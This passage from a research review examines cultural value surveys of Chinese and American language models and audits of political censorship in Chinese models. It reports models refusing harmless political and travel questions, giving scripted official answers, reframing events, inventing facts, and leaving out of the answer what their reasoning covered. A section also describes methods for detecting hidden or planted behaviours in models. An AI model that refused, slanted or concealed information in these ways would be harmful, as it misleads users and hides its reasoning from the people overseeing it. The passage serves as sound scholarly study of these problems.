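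In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) concluded the opposite, that models reflect the countries that made them. They collected 281 statements from the debating site Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 to set out the arguments on both sides and then agree or disagree. Each statement had a score from −2 to +2 on one or more of Hofstede's cultural dimensions. The American models agreed with banning unpaid internships, which counts towards low power distance, and the Chinese models did not.

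Their main comparison shows the two groups of models following the same trends as American and Chinese people on all six dimensions, but it uses only the statements on which the models in the two groups answered differently. When one group agrees with a statement and the other disagrees, their scores are opposite by construction, so the chart would show two distinct groups even if they had agreed on nearly everything else. The only real evidence in the comparison is that the differences go in the expected direction each time.

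Negru and colleagues got mixed results when they used all the relevant statements and asked each model in its home language. In their reading, Qwen followed the Chinese pattern on every dimension. DeepSeek scored low on power distance and masculinity, like the American models, and had the highest indulgence score of the four. All three scores contradict the usual picture of China. The researchers suggest that the two models may capture different sides of Chinese culture, or that DeepSeek's developers had international users in mind.

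The full table of scores doesn't support a division by country very well. On the English prompts, the differences across the six dimensions add up to only 0.81 between GPT-4.1 and Qwen and 0.75 between Llama and DeepSeek, compared with 2.88 between the two American models and 3.08 between the two Chinese models. The same cross-national pairs are also the closest when each model answers in its home language.

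How Negru and colleagues made the dataset may also have affected the result. They used the same four models to determine which statements were relevant to each dimension and what agreement with them meant. Human checkers confirmed the relevance labels in about 95 percent of the cases they examined, but their own scores for the statements differed by more than a point on average on power distance, individualism and masculinity. Many of the statements are also about Western policy, such as the American Electoral College or Brexit, and a Chinese model's opinion on Brexit probably does not show how much uncertainty Chinese culture tolerates.

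### Ambition, modesty and an earlier generation

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's questionnaire describes 40 people with different values and asks how similar the respondent is to each one. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave it to DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. All three rated kindness and concern for others highly, and DeepSeek did not put more weight on them than the other two. But it rated power and achievement much lower than they did, which Segerer interprets as consistent with a collectivist culture.

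The explanations that DeepSeek and Gemini gave with their ratings suggest that the two models simply differ over how a chatbot should answer a question about itself, a possibility Segerer acknowledges. Asked about a person who wants to impress others, DeepSeek replied that as an AI it had no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini also denied having a personal desire to impress, but reasoned that its developers do judge its performance, and chose the rating "a little like me". The statistical evidence is also thin, since the 95 percent interval for the effect, −5.28 to −0.10, barely excludes zero.

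The clearest report of collectivist values in Chinese models comes from an older paper, *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024). Liu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and Gemini with two Chinese models, ChatGLM-2 and Ernie, and found that the American models expressed individualist values and the Chinese models collectivist ones. But as Haslett and colleagues point out, the only human comparison was with 30 Chinese university students, whom the study treated as a stand-in for Westerners because young, educated people tend to be more individualist. Chinese models may have become more American since then. It is equally possible that Liu and colleagues would find the same difference today, because they used a different test and standard of comparison. Giving the old and new models the same questionnaire would show which explanation is right, but nobody seems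 to have done this.

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what they ask. A model can condemn corporal punishment, which Haslett and colleagues would count as American, and describe the average person as individualist, which Luther and Brown would count the same way. Without contradicting itself, the same model can also defend unpaid internships, which Negru and colleagues would count as Chinese, and deny having any ambition, which Segerer would see as a collectivist tendency. Haslett and colleagues' design deserves the most weight because it is the only one of the four that compares a model's own moral judgements with the answers that large numbers of Chinese and American people gave to nearly the same questions.

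### Survey answers and ordinary conversation

A survey score is useful only if it gives some indication of how a model will respond to the requests people usually make, and the evidence that it does is weak. Few people ask a chatbot to rate divorce from 1 to 10, but they do ask whether to leave a husband, or for help with a letter to their parents.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attempts to check whether models' self-reports are reliable. Kovač and colleagues found correlations below 0.3 between the values that models expressed and their behaviour in a donation task. Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models and compared items that ask about the same trait in opposite directions. People who agree with one kind of item tend to disagree with the other (correlations of about −0.7 to −0.8), but models that agreed with one kind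 tended to agree with the other too (+0.61 to +0.81). Haslett and colleagues standardised their ratings, which removes a uniform lean towards high numbers, so this tendency to agree probably doesn't explain their result on its own.

Technical settings also affect how far a model's answers are from Americans' answers. Libovický put the World Values Survey questions to four small models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, with different settings. When Qwen reasoned before answering and always chose its most probable next word, its mean squared distance from the American average was 0.199, almost three times the distance between Germany and Iran. When it reasoned but chose its words partly at random, as chatbots normally do, the distance fell to 0.062. Haslett and colleagues' finding could still hold, because a setting can move a model away from every country without changing which of two countries it is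 closer to.

People's answers to different questions are correlated. For example, those who want religion to play a larger role in society are also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický also measured how strongly each answer correlated with every other, and compared the resulting patterns. The distance between the national populations in the study ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. The distance between Qwen and the Americans reached 2.13 when Qwen gave only scores, because its answers were far more strongly correlated than people's are. A model can therefore match the American average on each question without having an outlook anything like an American's, and its opinion on one subject may be a poor guide to its opinion on another.

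*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether models' ratings carry over to other behaviour. It used 5,144 situations and 35 configurations of open-weight models, including Qwen. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs, and wrote free answers. In all 17 configurations with usable data, the model tended to choose the response it had rated higher, typically about 73 percent of the time if ties count as half. Only ten of the 17 passed all of the researchers' checks. The ranking of values in a model's ratings typically had a correlation of 0.73 with the ranking in its choices, but only 0.43 with the ranking in its free answers. Both correlations depend on software that labels the values in a text, and no configuration had enough labelled text to meet the researchers' standard.

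Didenko and colleagues describe a case involving a Chinese model, GLM-4.7. It gave its highest rating to a response about emotional support and financial advice, then chose a different response in every pairing. When it wrote its own answer, it concentrated on legal options and safety. Schwartz's questionnaire, which Segerer had used, performed worst. Its typical correlation with the values in the same model's free-text answers was close to zero (0.04), although this comes from only 14 configurations.

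Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, 224 short scenarios instead of asking them to describe themselves. Each scenario offers two defensible courses of action. In nearly all scenarios, the first is more traditional or obedient and the second more secular or independent. Across the four roles in the test, DeepSeek chose the second option in an average of about 66 percent of its answers and Qwen in about 64 percent. The American models ranged from 55 percent for Perplexity's Sonar Pro to 84 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5 at 58 percent. Both Chinese models were well within the American range and less traditional than several American models.

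This is good evidence that DeepSeek and Qwen do not form a separate group, but it does not show that their values are American, because nobody has given the scenarios to people. The test also always presented the two options in the same order, so a model that favoured the second option would look more secular than it is. Across all 20 models, the models chose the secular or independent option 80 percent of the time when they judged somebody else's behaviour, but 57 percent of the time when they acted as a person's agent. Rating whether an action is justifiable is closer to judging, so the surveys may make models look more liberal than they are when they carry out tasks.

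Realistic requests can reveal more than scenarios with two options. *IssueBench* (2025) contains about 2.5 million prompts, which combine templates for common writing tasks with hundreds of political issues. It found that eight models from four families had very similar leanings on the great majority of issues. One would expect this similarity if Chinese models write much as American ones do. But models can resemble one another without resembling Americans in general, so a comparison with people's answers is still necessary.

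### A test that could settle it

The best test would use real requests in Chinese and English, such as what to tell a daughter who doesn't want to marry or whether to report a colleague's mistake. Researchers would collect replies from Chinese and American models and from ordinary people in both countries. Readers from each country would then judge the values in the replies without knowing who or what had written them. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) follows part of this design by combining invented personal dilemmas with World Values Survey data, but it used no human annotators.

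The human sample would need more than two groups. Including British or German respondents would show whether the models' replies resemble those of Americans in particular or of Westerners in general, and breaking down the Chinese sample by age and education would show whether they resemble those of a group within China that national averages hide. If Chinese models' replies were closer to Americans' than to any other group's, that specifically American resemblance would need explaining. If they were equally close to those of young graduates in Shanghai, the resemblance to Americans would be much weaker evidence that Chinese developers had copied American models.

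## How the political censorship shows in the answers

The surveys of general values largely left out the subjects on which Chinese and American models differ most. Since early 2025, researchers have asked unmodified Chinese models thousands of political questions, and the censorship they found takes four main forms.

### Four forms

The censorship is most obvious when a model refuses to answer. When Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the response was an apology that described the model as an assistant "designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". This is stock language from American safety training, which does not call for refusing such a question.

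A set answer gives the user an official statement in place of a reply to the question, and this can happen even when the question has nothing to do with Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard, R1-0528 answered that China "does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States". According to the China Media Project, this closely follows the Chinese Foreign Ministry's line. The project got a detailed answer to the same question in English.

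Reframing is harder to notice because the answer is fluent and stays on the subject. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model that described tanks on Chang'an Avenue, which runs past Tiananmen Square, as a "military parade" conveying "grandeur and national pride". Other answers leave out the central fact or invent one. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about internet censorship in China. It wrote about lawful management and a clean online space, but didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu note that an error like this can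 also occur without censorship, since models invent facts about people who rarely appear in their training data.

The last form, a cut-off reasoning trace, occurs only in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, as R1 normally does. In the censored replies that Naseh and colleagues collected, R1 opened its reasoning section, closed it without writing anything, and gave a refusal or a set answer. When asked for the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it called Taiwan part of China's "sacred territory since ancient times". The empty section suggests that training taught the model a ready-made reply to the subject, which it now gives instead of working out an answer.

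### Subjects that bring it out

Naseh and colleagues started from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but were archived by China Digital Times, an independent news site. They drew up a list of 96 sensitive topics and gathered questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded every question that any of three American models flagged as harmful, then kept only those that R1 censored. This left 10,030 English prompts, on which R1's censorship rate is 100 percent by design. The collection is therefore more useful for showing how R1 censors than how often. R1 gave set answers to 97.3 percent of the prompts and refused the other 2.7 percent.

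To compare topics fairly, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each topic, and this time they kept all of them. R1 censored every question on 66 of the 96 topics, and more than 90 percent of the questions on 86 of them. The lowest rate was 67 percent, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's economic campaign of 1958 to 1962, which ended in famine. Every topic came from a list of subjects that Chinese censors suppress, so these rates don't show how often R1 censors its answers in ordinary conversation. They do show that the censorship isn't limited to questions selected because they trigger it.

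DeepSeek-V3 censored only 13.4 percent of the 10,030 prompts. It gave 1,296 set answers and 48 refusals, and most of the refusals were about Tiananmen. The prompts were chosen based on how R1 responded, and the collection leaves out any that V3 censors but R1 answers, so V3 appears less censored relative to R1 than it is. But R1 also censored nearly all the new questions, so the selection probably explains only a small part of the difference between the two models.

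Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones by asking each 145 questions, usually in 100 separate conversations per model. The questions came from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models' refusal rates ranged from zero to 2.8 percent.

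Thirty of the questions concerned less sensitive subjects, which people in China can look up on the search engine Baidu. The difference between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. This is good evidence that the refusals depend on the subject, since a general tendency to refuse would have affected the answers to all the questions. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for OpenAI's models. The rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was 8.3 percent, within the range for OpenAI's models.

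Three of the four Chinese models in this study date from 2023. Pan and Xu accessed the models through APIs, so their figures combine censorship in the weights with any filters the hosts applied. ChatGLM, which refused least, was based on a version released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation having increased refusals, but Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its lower refusal rate.

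Censorship can also affect questions that don't seem political. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall. They suspect it refused because of a nearby rock inscription praising Mao.

### Reasoning that doesn't reach the answer

A model can also reason about a sensitive subject at length and then leave it out of the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for this in R1 in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's own interface to ask the model, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 topics from the China Digital Times archive as a social issue in China. Only 12 topics (1.9 percent) were blocked outright, four with error messages and eight with empty replies.

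For the other topics, they calculated a relevance score:

relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning).

If a topic has four words, and all four appear in the reasoning but only one in the answer, the score is 25. Seventy-two topics, about 11 percent, scored zero. Most of these involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. None of the 20 comparison topics, which included the death of Elizabeth II and internet censorship in Iran, scored zero. Neither did any Chinese topic in technology or the environment, though the archive held censored articles on both.

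Counting words is a crude way to find omissions. An answer that calls a protest "the incident" could score zero even if it describes what happened, and a scripted answer that repeats the topic's name would score well. The comparison with the 20 ordinary topics helps, because synonyms should be about as common there, but 20 topics is a small sample.

Qiu and colleagues also fed R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 as a prompt and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's real answers used words such as "transparency", "oversight" and "government" less often than V3's replies did. This difference is weak evidence, because V3 received the reasoning without the original question and may have reviewed the text instead of completing it. Other words missing from R1's answers, including "review", "suggestion" and "improve", are typical of feedback on somebody else's draft.

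The two studies of R1 disagree about whether it reasons on these subjects. Qiu and colleagues found on-topic reasoning for every topic that wasn't blocked, whereas the censored replies in Naseh and colleagues' collection had none. Qiu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to smaller distilled models, but Naseh and colleagues ran their 10,030 prompts on the full R1. Language can't explain it either, because R1 also skipped its reasoning when Naseh and colleagues translated the prompts into Chinese. The wording may matter, since a request to comment on a topic is less pointed than most of the questions people post on Reddit. The software around the model may matter too, because a provider can insert the first words of the reasoning for the model to continue, and the same weights would then produce fewer empty reasoning sections.

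Reasoning that does appear may also be censored. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) found the official position on Taiwan inside R1's reasoning, along with a reminder to "accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". Comparing the reasoning with the answer would miss censorship that affects both.

### Why the measured rates differ

SpeechMap's tests, which the China Media Project analysed, used a broader definition of censorship than most. SpeechMap asked each model 50 sensitive questions and had an AI model grade the answers as complete, evasive or a denial. The original R1 gave complete answers to 30 percent of the questions in Chinese. The rates for DeepSeek's models in the four audits range from 2 to 100 percent.

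| Audit | Prompts | What counted as censorship | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | 10,030 in English, kept because R1 censored them | Set answer or refusal | R1 100% by design, V3 13.4% |
| Naseh and colleagues | 2,880 new questions in English on 96 sensitive topics | Set answer or refusal | R1 over 90% on 86 topics |
| Qiu and colleagues | 646 sensitive topics in Chinese | Error message or empty reply | R1 1.9% |
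| Qiu and colleagues | The same topics | No topic word in the answer | R1 about 11% |
| Pan and Xu | 145 political questions in Chinese | Short reply with a refusal phrase, or no reply | DeepSeek about 36% |
| SpeechMap | 50 sensitive questions in Chinese | Anything less than a complete answer | R1 70% |

If a model answered a question about Taiwan's government with a long paragraph on the One-China principle, Naseh and colleagues would count it as a set answer, and SpeechMap would count it as an evasion. Pan and Xu identify refusals by phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot" in replies under a length limit, so they would not count it as a refusal, although it might fail their separate test of accuracy. Qiu and colleagues would find the word "Taiwan" in the answer and give it a good score.

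Refusal counts miss most reframing. Yang and colleagues found that a search for refusal phrases caught 73 percent of refusals but only 4.6 percent of the answers that advanced the government's account. State-aligned framing is also hard to identify by reading the answers. Three human experts agreed almost perfectly on which answers were refusals (0.97 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), but much less on which used state-aligned framing (0.39). The study's AI judges missed more than half of the answers that most of the experts considered slanted.

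### The language of the question

R1 censors most heavily in Chinese and English. Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4o translate their prompts, and R1 censored 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81.3 percent in Korean and 61.2 percent in Farsi. The English rate of 100 percent is not comparable, because the researchers had chosen the prompts based on R1's English replies. The researchers suggest that the differences may reflect how much attention each language received in the censorship training.

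The *Nature* study found that chatbots' answers favour Beijing more in Chinese than in English, and the same is true of image-reading models. Yang and colleagues tested nine open-weight models that can read images, seven of them Chinese, on politically sensitive pictures and text questions. Across 21,708 answers, the Chinese models reframed 7.1 percent of the time in English and 18.7 percent in Chinese. The two foreign models, from Meta and the French company Mistral, did so 1.6 percent of the time in English and 6.4 percent in Chinese. The rise in the foreign models again points to Chinese training text as one cause.

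Pan and Xu likewise found more refusals in Chinese from every model, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, found the opposite pattern in some models. In February 2026, he asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in Chinese and English. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese but only one in English. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 2.5 72B each passed one fewer in English, while MiniMax M2 passed one more. Ko thinks the pattern suggests deliberate tuning for foreign audiences.

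The evidence for that is weak. The DeepSeek result depends on four questions, and Ko's test gives a p-value of 0.046, but an exact version gives 0.125. Ko also wrote the Chinese questions in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, while Pan and Xu used the simplified characters of the mainland. Traditional characters may lead a model to draw on Taiwanese writing, which would make its Chinese answers friendlier to Taiwan even if it doesn't treat English specially.

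His scoring is also strict. An answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government to pass, so one that neutrally described the dispute could fail. Elon Musk's Grok 3 got the same scores as the Chinese MiniMax M2, five in Chinese and six in English, and Mistral Large 3 did worse than both. The benchmark is better evidence about models with extreme scores. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Max failed all ten questions in both languages, though some of Qwen3 Max's failures were server errors, which suggest a filter on the hosted service.

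### Changes from version to version

DeepSeek's answers in Chinese became more uniform over the first half of 2025. On SpeechMap's questions, the share of complete answers fell from 52 percent for the original V3 to 30 percent for R1 and 2 percent (one question out of 50) for R1-0528. The original R1 often wrote a long list of points that included China's position, while R1-0528 tended to give a short statement in the language of Party slogans. In English, R1-0528 was about as open as the original R1 or slightly more so, but it still claimed that Arunachal Pradesh, a state administered by India, had belonged to China "since ancient times".

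The China Media Project links the change to DeepSeek's success at home. By the end of February 2025, one monitoring service had counted 72 local governments adapting DeepSeek's model for public services, and a company with such customers has more to lose from a wrong answer. The timing of the change is consistent with this explanation, as is its restriction to Chinese, the language those customers work in. But DeepSeek has not explained the change, so the link remains an inference.

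Over successive generations, Alibaba's image-reading models refused less and reframed more. Yang and colleagues compared four generations, released between August 2024 and November 2025, with the models' reasoning switched off.

| Model | Refusal | Reframing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The reframing also became more overt. The share of reframed answers that openly endorsed the official position rose from 47 percent for the oldest model to 75 percent for the newest.

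The rise has a p-value of 0.083. With only four models, an exact two-sided test of rank order can't give a lower value, so it couldn't have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. A bigger problem is that the models also changed in other ways. The typical answer grew from about 200 characters to about 800, which leaves more room for a slanted sentence. Newer models may also recognise more of the pictures, and a model can't give the official account of an event it hasn't recognised. All four models are small, so Alibaba's largest models may have developed differently.

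Still, China's security standards reward a change in this direction, because they limit refusals of political questions as well as unapproved answers.

### Political refusals by American models

American models also refuse political prompts, sometimes more often than Chinese ones do. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 3,600 prompts about several countries. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 63 percent of the prompts, compared with 39 percent for Qwen 2.5 32B and 37 percent for GPT-4o. A Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 refused 26 percent.

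The prompts were meant to provoke refusals. Half came from tweets that X had removed for breaking its rules or withheld at a government's request. The researchers adapted the rest from a public collection of prompts on subjects sensitive in China, applying them to six countries and making them more explicit. Naseh and colleagues had examined what appears to be an earlier version of that collection and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 percent of the prompts, because many were harmful regardless of the country they concerned. They built their own collection to exclude such prompts.

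To separate politics from harm, Yadav and colleagues then asked the models only whether they could answer questions about each prompt's topics. Refusals fell to 7 percent for GPT-4o and 5 percent for Qwen. The rate for Llama 3.1 was 27 percent, but that excludes the 87 percent of its replies that were irrelevant or nonsensical. Outright refusals were 3.5 percent of all its replies. This test doesn't distinguish Qwen from GPT-4o very well, since a model can agree to discuss a topic and then recite an official statement about it.

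Plain questions about Chinese politics distinguish GPT-4o from DeepSeek better than provocative prompts do. GPT-4o refused 37 percent of Yadav and colleagues' provocative prompts but none of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, of which DeepSeek refused about 36 percent. This suggests that GPT-4o refuses mainly because of the task, such as writing something inflammatory, while DeepSeek also refuses because of the subject. American models usually just decline, while R1 much more often goes on to give a government's position, as it did in 97 percent of the censored replies that Naseh and colleagues collected.

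American models also sometimes give Beijing's account. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 passed all ten of Ko's questions about Taiwan in English, but each failed two in Chinese. Western models' answers adopted the perspective of the People's Republic more often in Chinese than in English.

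## Whether the censorship enters in pretraining or post-training

Western models use official framing when they answer in Chinese, which suggests that censorship enters in pretraining. But DeepSeek models built on the same base differ from one another, which suggests that post-training also contributes. The most direct way to find out how much each stage contributes is to compare a base model with the assistant that the same company made from it.

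Pretraining could produce censorship if the data contains too much state-approved text or if accounts that contradict it have been filtered out. The assistant would then inherit the censorship from the base model. If the censorship comes from post-training, the base model should continue a sentence about June 1989 in any of the ways that people write about it, and the facts should remain in the assistant's weights even when it denies them.

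| Source of the censorship | Base model | Assistant | Facts that contradict the official account |
|---|---|---|---|
| State text in the pretraining data | Already leans towards the official account | Much the same | Present but outweighed |
| Filtered pretraining data | Vague or wrong about the subject | Much the same | Missing |
| Post-training | Continues the text in various ways | Refuses, recites or reframes | Present but seldom stated |

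A real model could combine all three. Base models are also hard to test. Given the opening of an article about Taiwan, a base model may continue in the style of the *People's Daily* or a Taipei newspaper, depending on which one the opening resembles. Comparing a base model fairly with an assistant requires a task that both can do.

### Seven base models and their assistants

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) used a multiple-choice test to measure how favourably seven pairs of open-weight models treat different countries. Each pair was a base model and the assistant built from it. Four pairs came from Chinese companies: Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, 01.AI's Yi 1.5 and Zhipu's GLM 4. The other three were Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 4 and Mistral 7B. All the models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

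Each question describes an incident between two countries. In one incident, a country shoots down a military aircraft that entered its airspace, killing the crew. One side blames a navigation error, while the other calls the incursion deliberate. The model has to say which country, A or B, acted more justifiably. The 79 incidents are templates, so Bladon and Bent could insert any of 28 pairs of countries and swap the aggressor with the defender.

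They didn't read the models' replies. They measured the probability that each model gave to the letters A and B as its next token, which is possible with a base model too. China's score averages two orderings of the same question:

score = ½ [log(P(A)/P(B)) with China as A + log(P(B)/P(A)) with China as B].

A model biased only toward the letter A scores zero. If it gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4 in both orderings, the two terms are +0.41 and −0.41, which cancel. A score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. Bladon and Bent also asked which country acted less justifiably, because a model with a real preference should then give the opposite answer. Only 31 of the 79 incidents passed this check consistently enough for the main analysis, though a looser standard that kept 75 gave results in the same direction.

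These are the Chinese models' scores on the English questions:

| Model | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| GLM 4 9B | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen's base model was statistically indistinguishable from neutral, but the assistant favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. No other model changed as much. GLM also moved towards China, but its base model behaved so unlike the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already been trained on instruction data, and they exclude it from their claims about base models. Baichuan's assistant ended close to neutral. 01.AI's post-training made Yi slightly less favourable to China. All three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04.

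Yi's result shows that these measurements are sensitive to answer format. Its assistant tends to open an answer with a bracket, as in "(A)", so it gave the bare letters very little probability. Before Bladon and Bent corrected for this, Yi seemed to have moved towards China.

Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training, and that six of the seven developers moved their models in the direction associated with their own country or region. Seven pairs are too few to establish the second claim. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight, although a test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives a p-value of 0.032. Calling the base models near neutral is also generous. Excluding GLM, their scores range from −0.73 to −0.15. A score of −0.73 means odds of about two to one against China, and is almost the same as the score of Yi's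 assistant, which Bladon and Bent describe as anti-China.

The result for Qwen is much stronger. Its assistant favoured China by more than 4 points each against the United States, Japan and France, but by only about 1 against Indonesia and Venezuela. Its average preference was almost the same for politically charged incidents, such as sovereignty disputes, as for more routine ones, such as airspace incursions. Qwen even favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one called Bretherland. When Bladon and Bent told it to answer as neutrally as possible, its preference on the main question fell from 3.09 to 1.37.

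A developer who trained only refusals and set answers on a list of forbidden subjects would have no obvious reason to produce such a broad preference. The effects of the political training may have spread beyond those subjects, or Alibaba's training examples may favour China more generally. Bladon and Bent can't tell whether the company intended the preference or produced it as a side effect of training for other goals.

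The preference was also much weaker when Qwen wrote out its reasoning before choosing. In 60 such answers, it chose China about as often as the other country, largely because it tended to pick option B whichever country was there. The probabilities behind its choices still favoured China, though the score was only +0.84, so someone who read just the verdicts might miss the preference.

Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that post-training may only make an existing leaning measurable. They think this is less likely for Qwen, because the test can clearly detect a preference in that model family. But it detected one only in the assistant. The base model put nearly all its probability on A or B, so it was answering in the right form, but it could still have been choosing letters without drawing on any attitudes to China it had learned in pretraining.

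The test also deliberately leaves out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, so it measures which country a model favours. A model could score zero while refusing every question about June 1989.

### Differences on sensitive prompts

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compared the *activations* of a Qwen2.5 7B base model and its assistant on the subjects that Bladon and Bent left out. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes a prompt. An assistant's activations differ from its base model's on almost any prompt, because post-training changes the model's tone, format and much else. The researchers needed to remove these ordinary differences to see what remained.

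They began with a copy of the base model and about 10,000 ordinary user prompts, drawn from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. For each prompt x and layer l, they recorded the assistant's activations aₗ(x) at the last token before the reply. They then trained the copy until its own activations cₗ(x) were as close to these as possible, by minimising

Σₓ Σₗ ‖cₗ(x) − aₗ(x)‖².

The trained copy imitates the assistant on everyday requests. The researchers gave both models new prompts and measured the distance that remained between them. The distance would be small for a subject that post-training had affected only through general changes, such as a more polite tone, because the copy would already have learned those from other prompts. If the assistant treats a subject in a special way that ordinary prompts don't bring out, the distance is large because the copy could not have learned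 that treatment.

The 518 groups of ten new prompts covered a wide range of ordinary requests and a few subjects the researchers had specified. For Qwen, the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics had the largest remaining distance of all 518. That distance was between 3.6 and 5.0 standard deviations above the benign average, depending on the measure.

Any assistant might differ from its base model on sensitive political subjects, so Haselhorst and colleagues repeated the procedure with Meta's Llama 2. The Chinese topics fell below the benign average, so turning a base model into an assistant does not always produce the difference found in Qwen. But this one control can't rule out every explanation other than censorship. Llama 2's pretraining data contained very little Chinese text, and its developers had little reason to address Chinese politics in post-training. An assistant trained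 to write balanced answers about China might also show a large distance.

The result for DeepSeek was much weaker. The Chinese topics were 1.76 standard deviations above average on one measure and 0.85 on the other, and they weren't among the ten highest groups on either. The model was an early 7B DeepSeek, which differs too much from V3 and R1 to support strong conclusions about them. Bladon and Bent had tried a DeepSeek model of the same size and dropped it because its answers to the two opposite questions were inconsistent.

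Even Qwen's signal was weaker than those from the models in which Haselhorst and colleagues, or other researchers, had planted hidden behaviours. One appendix describes the Qwen behaviour as deliberately trained, but the paper's limitations section says that this kind of comparison can't establish intent.

This is still better evidence about censorship than the multiple-choice test, because it concerns the sensitive subjects themselves and doesn't require a base model to answer questions. It shows that Alibaba's post-training changed how Qwen processes these subjects in particular, but it can't show that the base model was free of official framing, because the copy starts with everything the base model learned in pretraining. Any slant the base model and the assistant share would cancel out.

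### State media in the training text

The best evidence for an effect of pretraining comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* study of chatbots' answers in Chinese and English. The researchers searched CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from the web, for long overlaps with two collections of state-coordinated text. One held about 530,000 newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts, and the other held about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying Xi Jinping's ideas.

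About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX (1.64 percent) matched, about 41 times the number that come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the matching documents.

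Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models. They gave American models the first half of each of 1,000 phrases typical of state-coordinated text. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese text. They trained separate copies on scripted articles, other news from state-controlled media, and general Chinese web text. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same set of mostly English instructions and asked it political questions in Chinese. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China than the original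 almost 80 percent of the time. The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

The 80 percent figure means that GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred one answer to the other in four out of five comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no effect. It doesn't measure how large the differences were. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the model saw the scripted articles last, and later text tends to have a stronger influence. The effect shrank when the researchers used Chinese translations of the instructions. Post-training can therefore weaken a slant from pretraining even when nobody designed it to.

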